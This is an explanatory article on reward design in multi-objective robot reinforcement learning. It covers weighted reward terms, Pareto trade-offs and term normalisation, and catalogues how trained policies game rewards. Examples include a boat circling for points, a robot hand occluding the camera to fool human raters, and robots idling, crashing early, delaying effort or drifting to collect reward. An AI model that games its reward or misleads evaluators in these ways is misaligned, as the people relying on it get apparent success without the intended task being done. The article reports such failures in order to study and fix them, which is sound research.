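# Conflicting reward terms and reward hacking in multi-objective reinforcement learning for robots

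## What is a robot's reward made of, and when do its parts conflict?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller tries actions, the designer's formula gives each step a number (the reward), and a training algorithm adjusts the controller to collect more reward over time. For robots, the formula is usually a sum of several terms, because designers want the robot to do its job, save energy, spare its motors and move in a way people nearby can predict. These goals can conflict, and a robot may then earn a fair amount of reward without doing its job.

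One example of such a sum is the reward for a simulated mobile robot from Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) first trained the robot in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, and Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) used it again, with different numbers, in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*. The robot must drive to a goal on a randomised map with walls and temporary obstacles, some of them moving. A route planner supplies a reference path that accounts only for the walls, so the robot has to leave the path whenever a temporary obstacle blocks it. Each attempt, or episode, ends when the robot reaches the goal, hits something or has taken 300 steps. The reward has five terms.

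| Term | What earns it | Size before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Goal bonus | Reaching the goal | 100 (2024) or 10 (2026), once |
| Progress | Advancing along the reference path | −1 to 1 per step |
| Speed | Driving near the reference speed of 1.2 (top speed 1.5) | −1 to 1 per step |
| Smoothness | Small accelerations | −1 to 1 per step |
| Path keeping | Staying near the reference path | −1 to 1 per step |

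The speed term penalizes driving too fast about sixteen times as heavily as driving too slowly by the same small amount. A robot that stands still scores −0.97 on speed by the printed formula and a full 1 on smoothness. Collisions carry no penalty because, in the group's tests, a penalty mainly hindered exploration and did not lead to better final policies. The per-step terms run from −1 to 1 so that the robot can gain reward by staying alive. If every step could only lose reward, the robot could limit its losses by crashing at once. As printed, the path-keeping term rises with distance from the path, but both papers describe it as a penalty, so a minus sign is probably missing.

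### From reward to policy

At each step, the robot's state is a list of 178 numbers: the two latest scans from its laser rangefinder, its position and speed, the reference path and the goal. Its action is two numbers between −1 and 1 that set its forward and turning acceleration. The policy, the rule that maps state to action, is a small neural network with two layers of 256 units. Two scans help because a short history lets a policy infer motion from successive positions (Lee, 2026, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*).

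Training aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ was 0.99 for the mobile robot in 2024, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Because the return of any single episode is noisy, most current algorithms train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates the expected return from a state, or from a state and an action together.

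The algorithm changes the policy in small steps, so it can get stuck at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy would score higher. A common example is a robot that stands still to save energy. A little random motion uses energy and rarely reaches the goal, so similar policies all score lower, while a policy that drove the whole way might score far higher.

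Three training algorithms recur in this field. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) collects a batch of episodes with the current policy, makes actions more likely if they did better than the critic's estimate, and clips the training objective to discourage large changes to the policy. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains its policy towards actions that the critic rates highly and adds a bonus for randomness, which keeps the robot exploring. TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) trains a deterministic policy, adds noise to its actions for exploration, and uses the lower of two critics' estimates so that the policy does not learn to favour actions that only one critic overestimates.

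SAC and TD3 can learn from data collected by earlier policies, whereas PPO can make only a few passes over its latest batch. A stored step records a state, an action, the reward and the next state, and it remains valid whichever policy chose the action. The critics in SAC and TD3 take the action as an input, so they can learn from an old step combined with the action the current policy would take next. PPO uses episodes from its current policy to estimate how a small change to that policy would alter the return, and the estimate becomes outdated once the policy has changed. Lee recommends PPO where simulated data is easy to generate and SAC or TD3 where robot time is scarce, but warns that old data can introduce errors of its own. Reusing data also helps when the reward has several terms. If the robot stores each term separately, the designer can change the weights and recompute the reward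 of every old step, as Freitag and colleagues do in their staged training.

### Task terms and behaviour terms

The goal bonus and the progress term pay the mobile robot for doing its job. The other three say how it should do the job. With the first group as task terms and the second as behaviour terms, the reward is a weighted sum:

r = r_task + w · r_behaviour

In the 2024 version, the task part of the reward was the goal bonus plus 0.25 times progress, and a single weight w multiplied the behaviour part, which was the sum of speed, smoothness and path keeping. In 2026, Freitag and colleagues multiplied the progress part by (1 − w) and the behaviour part by w, which keeps the overall size of the reward steadier as w changes. They did not scale the goal bonus with w. The practical effect of a given w depends on the length of episodes and the size of each term.

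Legged robots tend to have more reward terms. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), which trains walking robots with SAC, uses separately weighted penalties for joint acceleration, abrupt changes of action, tilting, sliding feet, joints near their limits and contact on the wrong parts of the body. It also has a term for the time the feet spend in the air. Researchers commonly add all such terms into a single reward to train one policy.

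Papers use different names for these parts. Freitag and colleagues called them "base" and "constraint" rewards in 2024, then "base" and "auxiliary" rewards in 2026. The word "constraint" can mislead, because those terms were penalties that the policy could trade off against other rewards, not hard limits. *PPL* (2025), on legged robots in crawl spaces, uses "task" and "regularization" rewards. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), on a legged robot that crosses obstacles, also classes smoothing and joint-limit penalties as regularisation.

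The same quantity can also be a task term for one robot and a behaviour term for another. *PPL* treats tracking a commanded velocity as the task, because the robot's job is to go where the operator steers it. For the mobile robot, holding a reference speed is a behaviour term, because its job is to reach its destination. The designer judges which group a term belongs to, and any method that treats the two groups differently depends on that judgement.

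### When terms conflict

Researchers use "conflict" in two senses, and they call for different remedies.

*Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual formulation of conflict in the first sense, in which each objective has its own expected return and no single set of policy parameters maximises all of them at once. The mobile robot's smoothness term is highest when the robot never speeds up, brakes or begins a turn, but a robot that moves this way reaches the goal only by luck. Better training cannot remove this kind of conflict, so someone has to decide how much smoothness to give up.

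Behaviour terms do not always conflict with the task. In 2024, Freitag and colleagues penalised large actions across a set of standard simulated control problems, one of which, balancing a pole on a cart, requires small actions anyway. Conflict can also come from the rule for ending an episode rather than from the physics. *Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (2026) describes a robot with wheels and propellers that earns a small reward for every time step it stays upright. The robot can stay upright and still reach the goal, but reaching the goal ends the episode and stops these rewards. Unless the goal reward is large enough, the policy can earn more by lingering near the goal.

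In the second sense of conflict, one term hinders the exploration needed to learn the other, even though a skilled policy could satisfy both. The collision penalty that the Chalmers group left out is a clear example. By the end of training, a good navigator would rarely collide and so would incur almost no penalty, but a beginner collides so often that it learns to stop trying. Freitag and colleagues describe the same problem for a robot arm with an energy penalty. If the weight is too high, the arm never explores enough to learn the manipulation task, and if it is too low, training does not account for energy use.

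*Light-Loco-Parkour* reports a similar problem without any energy term. On stepping stones and balance beams, a policy trained from scratch tends to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling, and the reward for tracking the commanded velocity is never enough to make it cross. Crossing would satisfy both aims, but the early attempts end in falls. To fix this, the paper adds a bonus for forward speed within a band around the command.

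The two senses are hard to tell apart from training results. In 2024 Freitag and colleagues trained the mobile robot with eight behaviour weights between 0 and 1 and found that task performance and behaviour scores moved in opposite directions, which they took as evidence that the objectives conflict. This is evidence of some conflict, but the success rate could have fallen either because smooth driving and arriving are incompatible or because the penalties stopped the robot from learning to arrive. The same experiments suggest that the penalties' effect on learning explains a good part of the fall, since SAC kept a high success rate at every weight when training began with the task terms alone.

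### What people mean by "reward hacking"

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems, includes two well-known cases. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect finishing the race. The trained boat circled a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It caught fire and hit other boats, but scored 20% higher on average than human players. In the other case, people watched pairs of video clips and chose the one in which a robot hand seemed closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold it. The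 researchers fixed this by adding visual depth cues.

In both cases, training successfully optimised the wrong reward. Dharna and colleagues add that the formula alone would not have revealed the problem in CoastRunners, because the exploit depended on where the targets were and on the fact that they reappeared. The mobile robot's progress term is safer in this respect because it rewards forward movement along the path and penalises backward movement, so going back and forth earns almost nothing.

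Robotics papers also use "reward hacking" in another sense. In 2026, Freitag and colleagues applied it to local optima in which a policy satisfies only some of the reward terms, such as when a robot saves energy by staying still. In 2024, they had called the same behaviour a local optimum. The reward in such a case may be sound, because a policy that did the task would earn more, but training has failed to find that policy. Both usages fit a broad definition of reward hacking as earning high reward in a way that fails what the designer wanted, although a robot stuck in a local optimum may not earn a very high reward.

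A wrong reward needs rewriting, because a better optimiser will only exploit it more thoroughly. If the reward is sound but learning gets stuck, the training method needs to change instead. Published descriptions often leave unclear which problem occurred. For example, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) includes a term to stop a four-legged robot from staying put and collecting its smoothness and foot-placement rewards, but either problem could cause that behaviour. Comparing the exploit's return with that of a policy that completes the task would show which one did.

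### One policy or many

In most robotics work, "multi-objective" means that the reward has many terms, which the designer adds into one number to train one policy. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a routine in which the designer assigns rewards and penalties to events, trains the policy, watches the result, and re-engineers the reward until the behaviour is acceptable. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) reports, drawing on earlier studies of practice, that nearly all expert practitioners choose the weights of the reward terms by trial and error.

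In the field of multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward stays a list of numbers, one per objective, and the usual aim is to find a set of policies with different trade-offs. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The outcomes of the policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front. For the mobile robot, a policy that arrives early with hard braking and one that arrives late but smoothly could both lie on the front, and the user would choose between them after comparing their arrival times and braking.

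The thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides multi-objective reinforcement learning methods into those that return a single policy and those that approximate the whole Pareto front. Single-policy methods typically assume that the user's preferences are known, and may keep a separate critic for each objective until it is time to choose an action.

Hayes and colleagues argue that the common routine is a semi-blind search that may stop at an acceptable policy far from the best available. They also argue that it leaves engineers to guess at trade-offs that the people affected should decide. They cite two studies of an industrial clutch that had to engage quickly and smoothly. The first combined the two aims in one reward and got acceptable results, and the second tried several ways of combining them and found better policies. The argument seems strongest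 where preferences differ between users or change over time. A warehouse robot with one owner and one job may need only a single good policy, and as Mone and colleagues acknowledge, finding a whole set of policies takes a lot of computation.

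## What do the weights on the reward terms decide?

The weights set the exchange rate between reward terms. If smoothness has a weight of 2 and the task has a weight of 1, a policy that loses one point of smoothness must gain more than two points of task reward to increase its total reward.

The same rate holds for whole episodes as for single steps. Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025), in *AMOR*, a method for controlling robotic characters, derive this from the fact that returns are sums and expected returns are averages:

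E[Σ γᵗ (w · rₜ)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

Here rₜ is the list of rewards at step t, w is the list of weights, and the dot means multiplying each reward by its weight and adding the results. A designer can therefore total each term separately over an episode and apply the weights at the end.

### Four policies and one weight

Suppose a robot can learn any of four policies, and each policy's score is its task return plus λ times its smoothness return. The returns below are invented for illustration.

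| Policy | Task return | Smoothness return | Score at λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 3.1 | λ = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, fast | 100 | −60 | 70 | 64 | −86 | −98 |
| B, moderate | 80 | −25 | 67.5 | 65 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| C, idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D, cautious | 60 | −20 | 50 | 48 | −2 | −6 |

A has 20 more task points than B but 35 fewer smoothness points, so it scores higher than B only if λ, the weight on smoothness, is below 20/35, or about 0.57. B has 80 more task points than C but 25 fewer smoothness points, so it scores higher than C only if λ is below 80/25, or 3.2. A therefore has the highest score when λ is below 0.57, B when λ is between 0.57 and 3.2, and C when λ is above 3.2.

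B remains the best policy as λ rises fivefold, from 0.6 to 3.1. But raising λ by about another 6%, to 3.3, gives the best score to a policy that never moves instead of B, which does most of the task. A designer who has raised a weight several times without visible effect therefore has little reason to think the next increase is safe.

Real robots have a continuous range of possible policies, and the best one often changes gradually with the weight. It can still change abruptly where two very different behaviours have nearly equal scores. Idling is often one of the two, because it incurs such small penalties. Near such a point, chance in training may also decide which behaviour the robot learns.

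### Compromises that no weight selects

No other policy beats D on both smoothness and task performance. A and B are less smooth, and C does less of the task. D is therefore on the Pareto front of these four outcomes, and a user might well want it. Yet D never has the highest score, because it beats B only when λ is above 4 and C only when λ is below 3. It comes closest at λ = 3.2, where it is 4 points behind both B and C.

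On a plot of task return against smoothness return, outcomes with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on λ. Maximising the sum means moving that line outwards as far as it can go while still touching an achievable outcome. D sits in a dent between B and C, so at any slope at least one of them lies farther out, and D never maximises the sum.

In *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) explained this limit for optimisation in general and examined why evenly spaced weights tend to give unevenly spaced outcomes. In the example, the eleven values of λ from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5 give A twice, B five times and C four times. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) applied the criticism to reinforcement learning in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, and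 argued for systems that produce a set of solutions approximating the front.

If the robot chooses at random before each episode, following B with a probability of 78% and C otherwise, its average return is (62.4, −19.5), which is better than D on both counts. So if only averages matter, the weighted sum loses nothing by missing D. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* accordingly describes the weighted sum's limit as an inability to find deterministic policies in the concave parts of the front.

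Whether the random mixture is acceptable depends on the user. A warehouse may prefer a robot that works cautiously every time to one that refuses 22% of its jobs. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) give an example of the opposite preference. They compare two taxi services that make the same average progress. One always drops its passengers halfway, and the other completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the one that cancels. In both cases the user cares about something that average returns leave out. A weighted sum may also fail to express a preference for fairness between several users, and researchers use non-linear formulas for that.

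It is unclear how often dents matter for robots. Alegre and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe the fronts in continuous robot control as typically convex, meaning free of dents. If so, weights could reach every trade-off. Exceptions seem likely where a robot must make a large effort before it earns any reward, since half the effort may then earn much less than half the reward.

### Why the written weight is not the effective weight

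Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so only their ratios affect which policy is optimal. The overall scale can still affect training. With SAC, for example, doubling every weight halves the relative importance of the bonus for randomness unless the algorithm adjusts that bonus.

Even the ratios between weights can mislead, because they depend on the units of each term. Switching a distance term from metres to millimetres multiplies its influence by a thousand if the weight stays the same. Some quantities have no obvious common unit. Knox and colleagues point out that the penalties for breaking traffic law include fines, lost time and possibly prison, which a designer would have to combine into one number. They suggest expressing every outcome in money, perhaps based on what people would pay for it. Governments already do this for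 some risks. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life, which lets planners price a small reduction in the risk of death.

How often a reward term is given matters as much as its size. The mobile robot from Chalmers could earn up to 1 point per step for smoothness, before weighting, and 100 points once for reaching the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the maximum smoothness reward over 300 steps is worth about 95 points at the start of the episode, while a goal bonus 100 steps away is worth about 37. With a discount factor of 0.95, the smoothness total would fall to about 20 and the bonus to about 0.6. The ratio of smoothness reward to goal bonus would rise from less than 3:1 to more than 30:1 with no change to the weights. Running the controller twice as fast would also double the number of smoothness rewards per second.

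Readers need more than the weights to understand a published reward. Knox and colleagues examined ten driving papers in detail, and only one fully described the reward, the discount factor, the conditions for ending an episode and the length of a time step. Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers behind the other nine to get the missing details.

The spread of a term's scores matters too, because a term affects the choice between policies only if they score differently on it. Suppose a smoothness term can range from −1 to 1, but every policy the robot tries scores between 0.9 and 1. At equal weights, a term whose scores span the full range can shift the total twenty times as much.

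### Putting the terms on a common scale

A simple remedy is to give all the terms the same range, as the Chalmers group did with its per-step terms. This corrects for differences in units but not for differences in frequency and spread. Another option is to divide each term by its spread, measured during training.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) applies this second idea to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm used mainly to train language models. In GRPO, the policy makes a group of attempts from the same starting point. The algorithm adds up the reward terms for each attempt, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals. The result, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of that attempt.

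Ichihara and colleagues prove that, when reward terms are uncorrelated and groups are large, the correlation between a term and the advantage equals the term's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. If two terms have standard deviations of 5 and 1, the correlations are about 0.98 and 0.20, so the policy learns mostly from the first term. MO-GRPO normalises each term separately before adding them, which makes both correlations about 0.71. The same problem probably affects robots trained with PPO. Alegre and colleagues note that PPO programs also commonly normalise advantages, and their own method does so after combining the terms.

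In an example from the MO-GRPO paper, the order of adding and normalising the reward terms changes which attempt ranks best. Three attempts score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on one term, and 0.15, 0.13 and 0.05 on another. Adding the terms before normalising gives advantages of −1.26, 0.07 and 1.19, so the third attempt ranks best. (The paper prints slightly different advantages, which do not follow from its inputs.) Normalising each term before adding gives −0.30, 0.46 and −0.16, so the second ranks best.

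Normalising in effect multiplies the second term's relative weight by about 7.6. This helps if the original scales were arbitrary, as they often are, but it overrides the designer's choice if they were deliberately set to trade one term off against the other. Multiplying a term by a positive number before normalising doesn't change MO-GRPO's result, so a designer who wants one term to count more has to apply the weight afterwards. Dividing by the spread may also amplify noise when all the attempts score almost the same on a term.

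In the paper's one simulated robot test, a two-joint arm is rewarded for staying close to four targets at once, with one reward term per target. Over five seeds, MO-GRPO earned 1.48 ± 0.26 per step, compared with 1.29 ± 0.24 for GRPO and about 1.76 for the best possible policy. With the standard deviation of one term raised to 2, MO-GRPO earned 1.40 ± 0.25 and GRPO earned 1.14 ± 0.21. MO-GRPO's gain over GRPO came from the other three terms, as the theory predicts.

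This evidence is modest because the ranges overlap, and with five seeds chance could account for much of the difference. The test also suits the method, because the aim was to maximise a plain sum of four similar terms. We can infer little from it about a robot whose task should count for more than its smoothness.

### How designers choose the weights

Knox and colleagues studied 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, and looked closely at ten of them. Eight of the research teams described how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had started from a weighted sum and revised its weights or terms by trial and error.

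To check the results, Knox and colleagues compared the total reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could make this comparison, seven gave the crash the higher total.

They then worked out how many crashes each reward would tolerate. The method is to find the chance of success, p, at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

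G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

For example, if a successful trip is worth 100 points, a crash −300 and staying parked 0, then p is 0.75. The reward favours driving as long as the car completes more than three trips per crash. This threshold is easier to judge as a distance. If a full trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, it is one crash every 35 km.

None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the paper's rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest allowed a crash rate about 2,000 times that estimate. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real safety standards do not apply, and the calculation leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. These limitations are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

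A low collision penalty can help early in training, because a heavy one can keep the policy from exploring, as the Chalmers group found. Knox and colleagues argue, however, that the reward defining the task should not depend on the learner's current skill. A designer could decide on the right penalty, begin training with a smaller one and raise it as the policy improves. Alternatively, a firm limit on collisions would avoid the need to guess how much a collision should count against the other reward terms.

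Knox and colleagues also worried that trial and error would fit a reward to the algorithm used to test it. Booth, Knox and colleagues looked for evidence of this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Of the 24 experts they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Their experiments used a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its task is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The reward assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst (hungry or not, thirsty or not).

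After removing some obviously unsuitable rewards, the authors tested 5,196. They trained ten agents on each with a simple learning algorithm and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the actual task. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. They also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards written by experts. The highest correlation between any two algorithms' rankings was 0.25, for PPO and a related method, A2C.

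Some of these low correlations have causes other than overfitting in the usual sense. The discount factor changes which policy is best under a given reward, as the goal bonus example showed. The rankings also depended on performance throughout training, so a reward that led to a good policy slowly would rank low. Whatever the cause, a designer may need to retune weights that work in one setup before using them in another.

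Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Only 47% submitted a reward whose best policy was correct when the food and water were in opposite corners. Most participants (83%) rated how good each state was without working out how the rewards would add up. One participant gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink for the whole episode.

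The paper also reports that 68% of the 22 participants who could be assessed had overfitted their rewards. The test was lenient, since it counted anyone who had tried and dropped a reward that beat their final one under at least one of three standard algorithms, by a margin of only 4 steps per 200-step episode. The finding about invalid rewards is more convincing, although a grid world is very different from a robot with ten or more reward terms.

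Weights that work in simulation may not work on a real robot. Alegre and colleagues report that smoothness terms typically need much higher weights on real hardware. With a fixed reward, changing a weight means retraining the policy, so they train a single policy that takes the weights as an input and adjust the weights after training.

Some researchers have since tried to make the choice of weights less haphazard. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that work on autonomous driving still paid too little attention to reward design, including how to combine objectives and resolve their conflicts. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how closely a reward ranks example episodes the way an expert does, so a designer can reject a poor reward before training on it. It was tested with 11 practitioners on a version of the same grid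 world. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) applies the measure to people tuning weights for a simulated lunar lander. The expert whose preferences served as the standard was one of the authors, so it is still unclear how well the measure works when outside experts disagree.

Language models can now write a reward function, train a policy on it, and revise the reward based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such systems and finds that extra rounds bring less and less improvement. The paper suggests this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. In one round on a button-pressing task, the policies trained on eight generated rewards ranged from 0% to 89% success.

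A high score did not guarantee good behaviour. One policy for scratching a simulated patient's itch did well on the benchmark's standard reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. It scored poorly on the benchmark's separate measure of human preferences. Automated tuning can try far more weights than a person could, but someone still has to choose the score that guides the search.

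## How can a policy collect reward without doing the task?

A training algorithm compares policies only by the reward they earn, so it can favour a behaviour that nobody intended. Robotics papers describe at least seven ways this happens. Each results from a particular kind of reward term or from the way the return sums rewards over time. Most have a known fix, but several of the fixes create new loopholes. The numbers in the small calculations are invented unless a paper is named.

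### Standing still

A robot that stays idle avoids penalties for energy use, jerky actions and sliding feet. A reward term for keeping something in place gives it even more incentive to stay idle.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion*, which trains a simulated four-legged robot to step on a sequence of targets, includes a reward term that the robot can collect by standing still. The robot steps with two feet at a time. If both land in the centre of their targets together, it earns a one-time reward of 9 points before weighting, and the next pair of targets appears. The other two feet earn up to 1.5 points each at every time step for staying on their previous targets, because the robot might otherwise lift them as soon as they touched. At equal weights, standing on old targets for three time steps can earn as much as one perfect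 pair of footsteps. A walking robot also collects some of the staying reward, so this comparison somewhat overstates the incentive to stand still.

The paper fixes this by adding a reward term based on the controller's built-in stepping clock. One of the policy's outputs sets the clock's frequency, and the clock spends half of each cycle in its swing phase, when feet should be in the air. The added term rewards the robot in proportion to the frequency whenever the clock is in that phase, so a stopped clock gives no reward and a clock running at frequency f gives f/2 per time step on average. However, this term rewards stepping even if the robot doesn't go anywhere. The paper also has a higher-level controller that uses the trained critic to pick footstep targets. If it picked only the targets that the critic valued most, the robot would step on the spot. A further term for moving in a chosen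 direction prevents this.

How strongly an effort penalty favours idling depends on its weight. Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes*, showed this with a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. The cost at each step is

α² + wτ²

where α is the angle from upright, τ is the motor's torque and w is the weight on effort. Their simplest controller has one adjustable number, θ, and applies a torque of θ times the angle, so they could plot the cost of every possible controller in a single curve.

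The curve has two low points, one at a θ of about −0.1, where the motor balances the pendulum, and one near zero, where the motor does almost nothing and the pendulum hangs down. Raising w brought the two points closer in value, relative to the controllers around them, so a search was more likely to end with the pendulum hanging down. Longer episodes also made this false optimum more pronounced. For a simulated humanoid, the equivalent is lying on the ground, which Hämäläinen and colleagues say can easily result from too large an effort penalty.

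### Ending the episode early

One way to stop a robot from lying down is to end the episode when it falls. Hämäläinen and colleagues ended theirs when the pendulum leaned more than 2 radians (about 115°) from upright, so it could not settle at the bottom. But the controller still received a penalty at every step, so shorter episodes had a lower total penalty. This created a new false optimum at θ = 0.5, where the motor pushes the pendulum past the limit and ends the episode early.

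Per-step penalties can give a robot a very large incentive to end an episode early. Suppose a robot loses 0.5 points per step over a 300-step episode, with a discount factor of 0.99. It loses 47.5 discounted points if it completes the episode, but only 0.5 if it crashes on the first step. If the only positive reward is a task bonus on the last step, the bonus must be about 950 points before completing the episode gives a higher return than crashing at once.

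A penalty for ending the episode early removes the incentive to do so if it exceeds the penalties the robot would avoid, which total about 47 points here. An alive bonus, added at every step until the episode ends, also works, and in this example 0.5 points per step is enough to break even. Both values depend on the size of the other penalties, so a designer who later raises the energy weight has to check them again. An alive bonus that is too large creates the opposite incentive, to prolong the episode, as with the stair-climbing robot that could collect more reward by lingering near its goal than by reaching it.

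Hämäläinen and colleagues suggest instead converting each cost into a reward of e^(−cost), which always lies between 0 and 1. No step can then lose points, and there is no bonus to tune, but progress was slower in their pendulum tests. They also point out that a policy could exploit such a reward by optimizing only some of the terms, since even a huge error on one term loses at most the one point that term can contribute.

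Legged-robot code often takes the blunter approach of replacing any negative total reward with zero. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config* does this by default through the setting only_positive_rewards. LeggedGym-Ex builds on legged_gym, an earlier codebase for training legged robots, and keeps most of its conventions.

Clipping the total reward at zero removes the gain from crashing, but it also removes information about how large the penalties are. A step with 0.3 points of task reward and 0.4 of penalties scores zero, as does a step with 0.3 of task reward and 4 of penalties. Penalties begin to shape behaviour only once the task reward exceeds them. That may help early in training, when penalties could otherwise teach the policy to avoid attempting the task. But if every step's total is below zero before clipping, the policy gets no signal about which actions are better.

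Despite these problems, designers have good reason to end episodes early. Dharna and colleagues explain that a robot may walk well for ten seconds, fall, and then thrash on the ground for the rest of the episode. Penalties from the thrashing count against the earlier good steps. Ending episodes early also normally suppresses gaits that begin with a fall. In one case from their collection, researchers removed the height limit from a simulated humanoid while searching for as many different gaits as possible. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost never touching the ground.

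### Putting the cost off

Discounting gives later penalties less weight, so a robot has a reason to delay. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, found this problem in ANYmal, a four-legged robot that had six seconds to reach a point 1 to 5 m away. The robot received its task reward only in the last second, based on its distance from the target, which left it free to choose its own route and gait. Penalties for joint torque, collisions, abrupt actions and hard footfalls applied throughout the episode. The policy learned to wait until the last moment and then run.

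Suppose the walk takes 100 steps with a penalty of 1 point each, the robot has 250 steps, and the discount factor is 0.99. Under each of these three plans, the robot arrives in time to earn the same task reward.

| Plan | Total effort | Discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Walk at once | 100 | 63.4 |
| Wait 150 steps, then walk | 100 | 14.0 |
| Wait 200 steps, then sprint for 50 | 125 | 13.2 |

The sprint takes the most effort and has the lowest discounted cost. As Rudin and colleagues note, a real battery does not discount.

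Their fix is a small penalty at every step on which the robot moves slower than 0.1 m/s while more than 0.5 m from the target. The required size of this penalty depends on the discount factor, γ. Postponing a trip by one step multiplies its total discounted movement penalty, C, by γ, which reduces it by (1 − γ)C. If the stalling penalty is larger than that reduction, waiting lowers the robot's return. In the example, the threshold is 0.01 × 63.4, or about 0.63 points per step, nearly two-thirds of the per-step penalty for walking. A robot could avoid the stalling penalty by pacing on the spot, but it would then incur the movement penalties that waiting avoids.

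A discount factor closer to 1 also weakens the incentive to delay. At 0.999, waiting 150 steps cuts the discounted penalty for walking by 14%, compared with 78% at 0.99. Rudin and colleagues write that the factor must stay below 1 to keep PPO stable, so some of the incentive remains.

If the final reward period is too short, the robot learns to lean or jump towards the target at the last moment. In simulation, the episode ends before the fall has any consequences, but a real robot would crash. Giving the reward over a full second forced the robot to stop and stand.

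The late reward was still worth these complications because it let the robot cross wider gaps. In simulation, the robot could cross gaps of up to 1.2 m with a success rate of at least 95%. The limit was 0.65 m when the same task reward was given throughout the episode, and 0.15 m for a policy trained to track a commanded velocity.

### Drifting near the target

Many walking robots have to match a commanded speed, and the usual reward for this is a bell-shaped curve,

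r = exp(−e²/σ²)

where e is the error in speed and σ sets the width of the bell. The reward is smooth and stays between 0 and 1, but it is almost flat near the target. With σ = 0.5 m/s, a robot that should be standing still and creeps along at 0.2 m/s earns 0.85 of a possible 1 point. At 0.1 m/s it earns 0.96.

Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, reports that a simulated humanoid trained with this reward crept forward every time the command was zero. Bora trained one policy for a 1.91 m humanoid in four stages on a laptop, with one seed and no real robot. The measurements are therefore illustrative, and another training run might give different ones. The paper's short proofs do not depend on the run, and a reader can check them in a few minutes.

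Drifting at a low speed v lowers the bell-curve reward by about v²/σ². Suppose drifting also adds reward in proportion to v, perhaps because slow stepping is easier to balance than standing. For a small enough v, a gain proportional to v exceeds a loss proportional to v², so standing still cannot be the best choice. If the gain is 1 point per m/s at low speeds, the total reward peaks at a drift of about 0.13 m/s.

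Bora fixes this with a second penalty, λ|v|, that applies only when the command is to stand still. This penalty is proportional to speed, so even a small drift reduces the total reward whenever λ is larger than the benefit per m/s. At 0.02 m/s, the robot loses 0.03 points with a λ of 1.5, about 19 times what it loses on the bell curve. With this λ, the measured drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

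Narrowing the bell to σ = 0.1 m/s would reduce the reward for drifting at 0.2 m/s to only 0.02 points, but it would also bring the bell's flat outer part closer to the centre. A policy early in training that improved its error from 0.5 to 0.4 m/s would then get practically the same reward as before.

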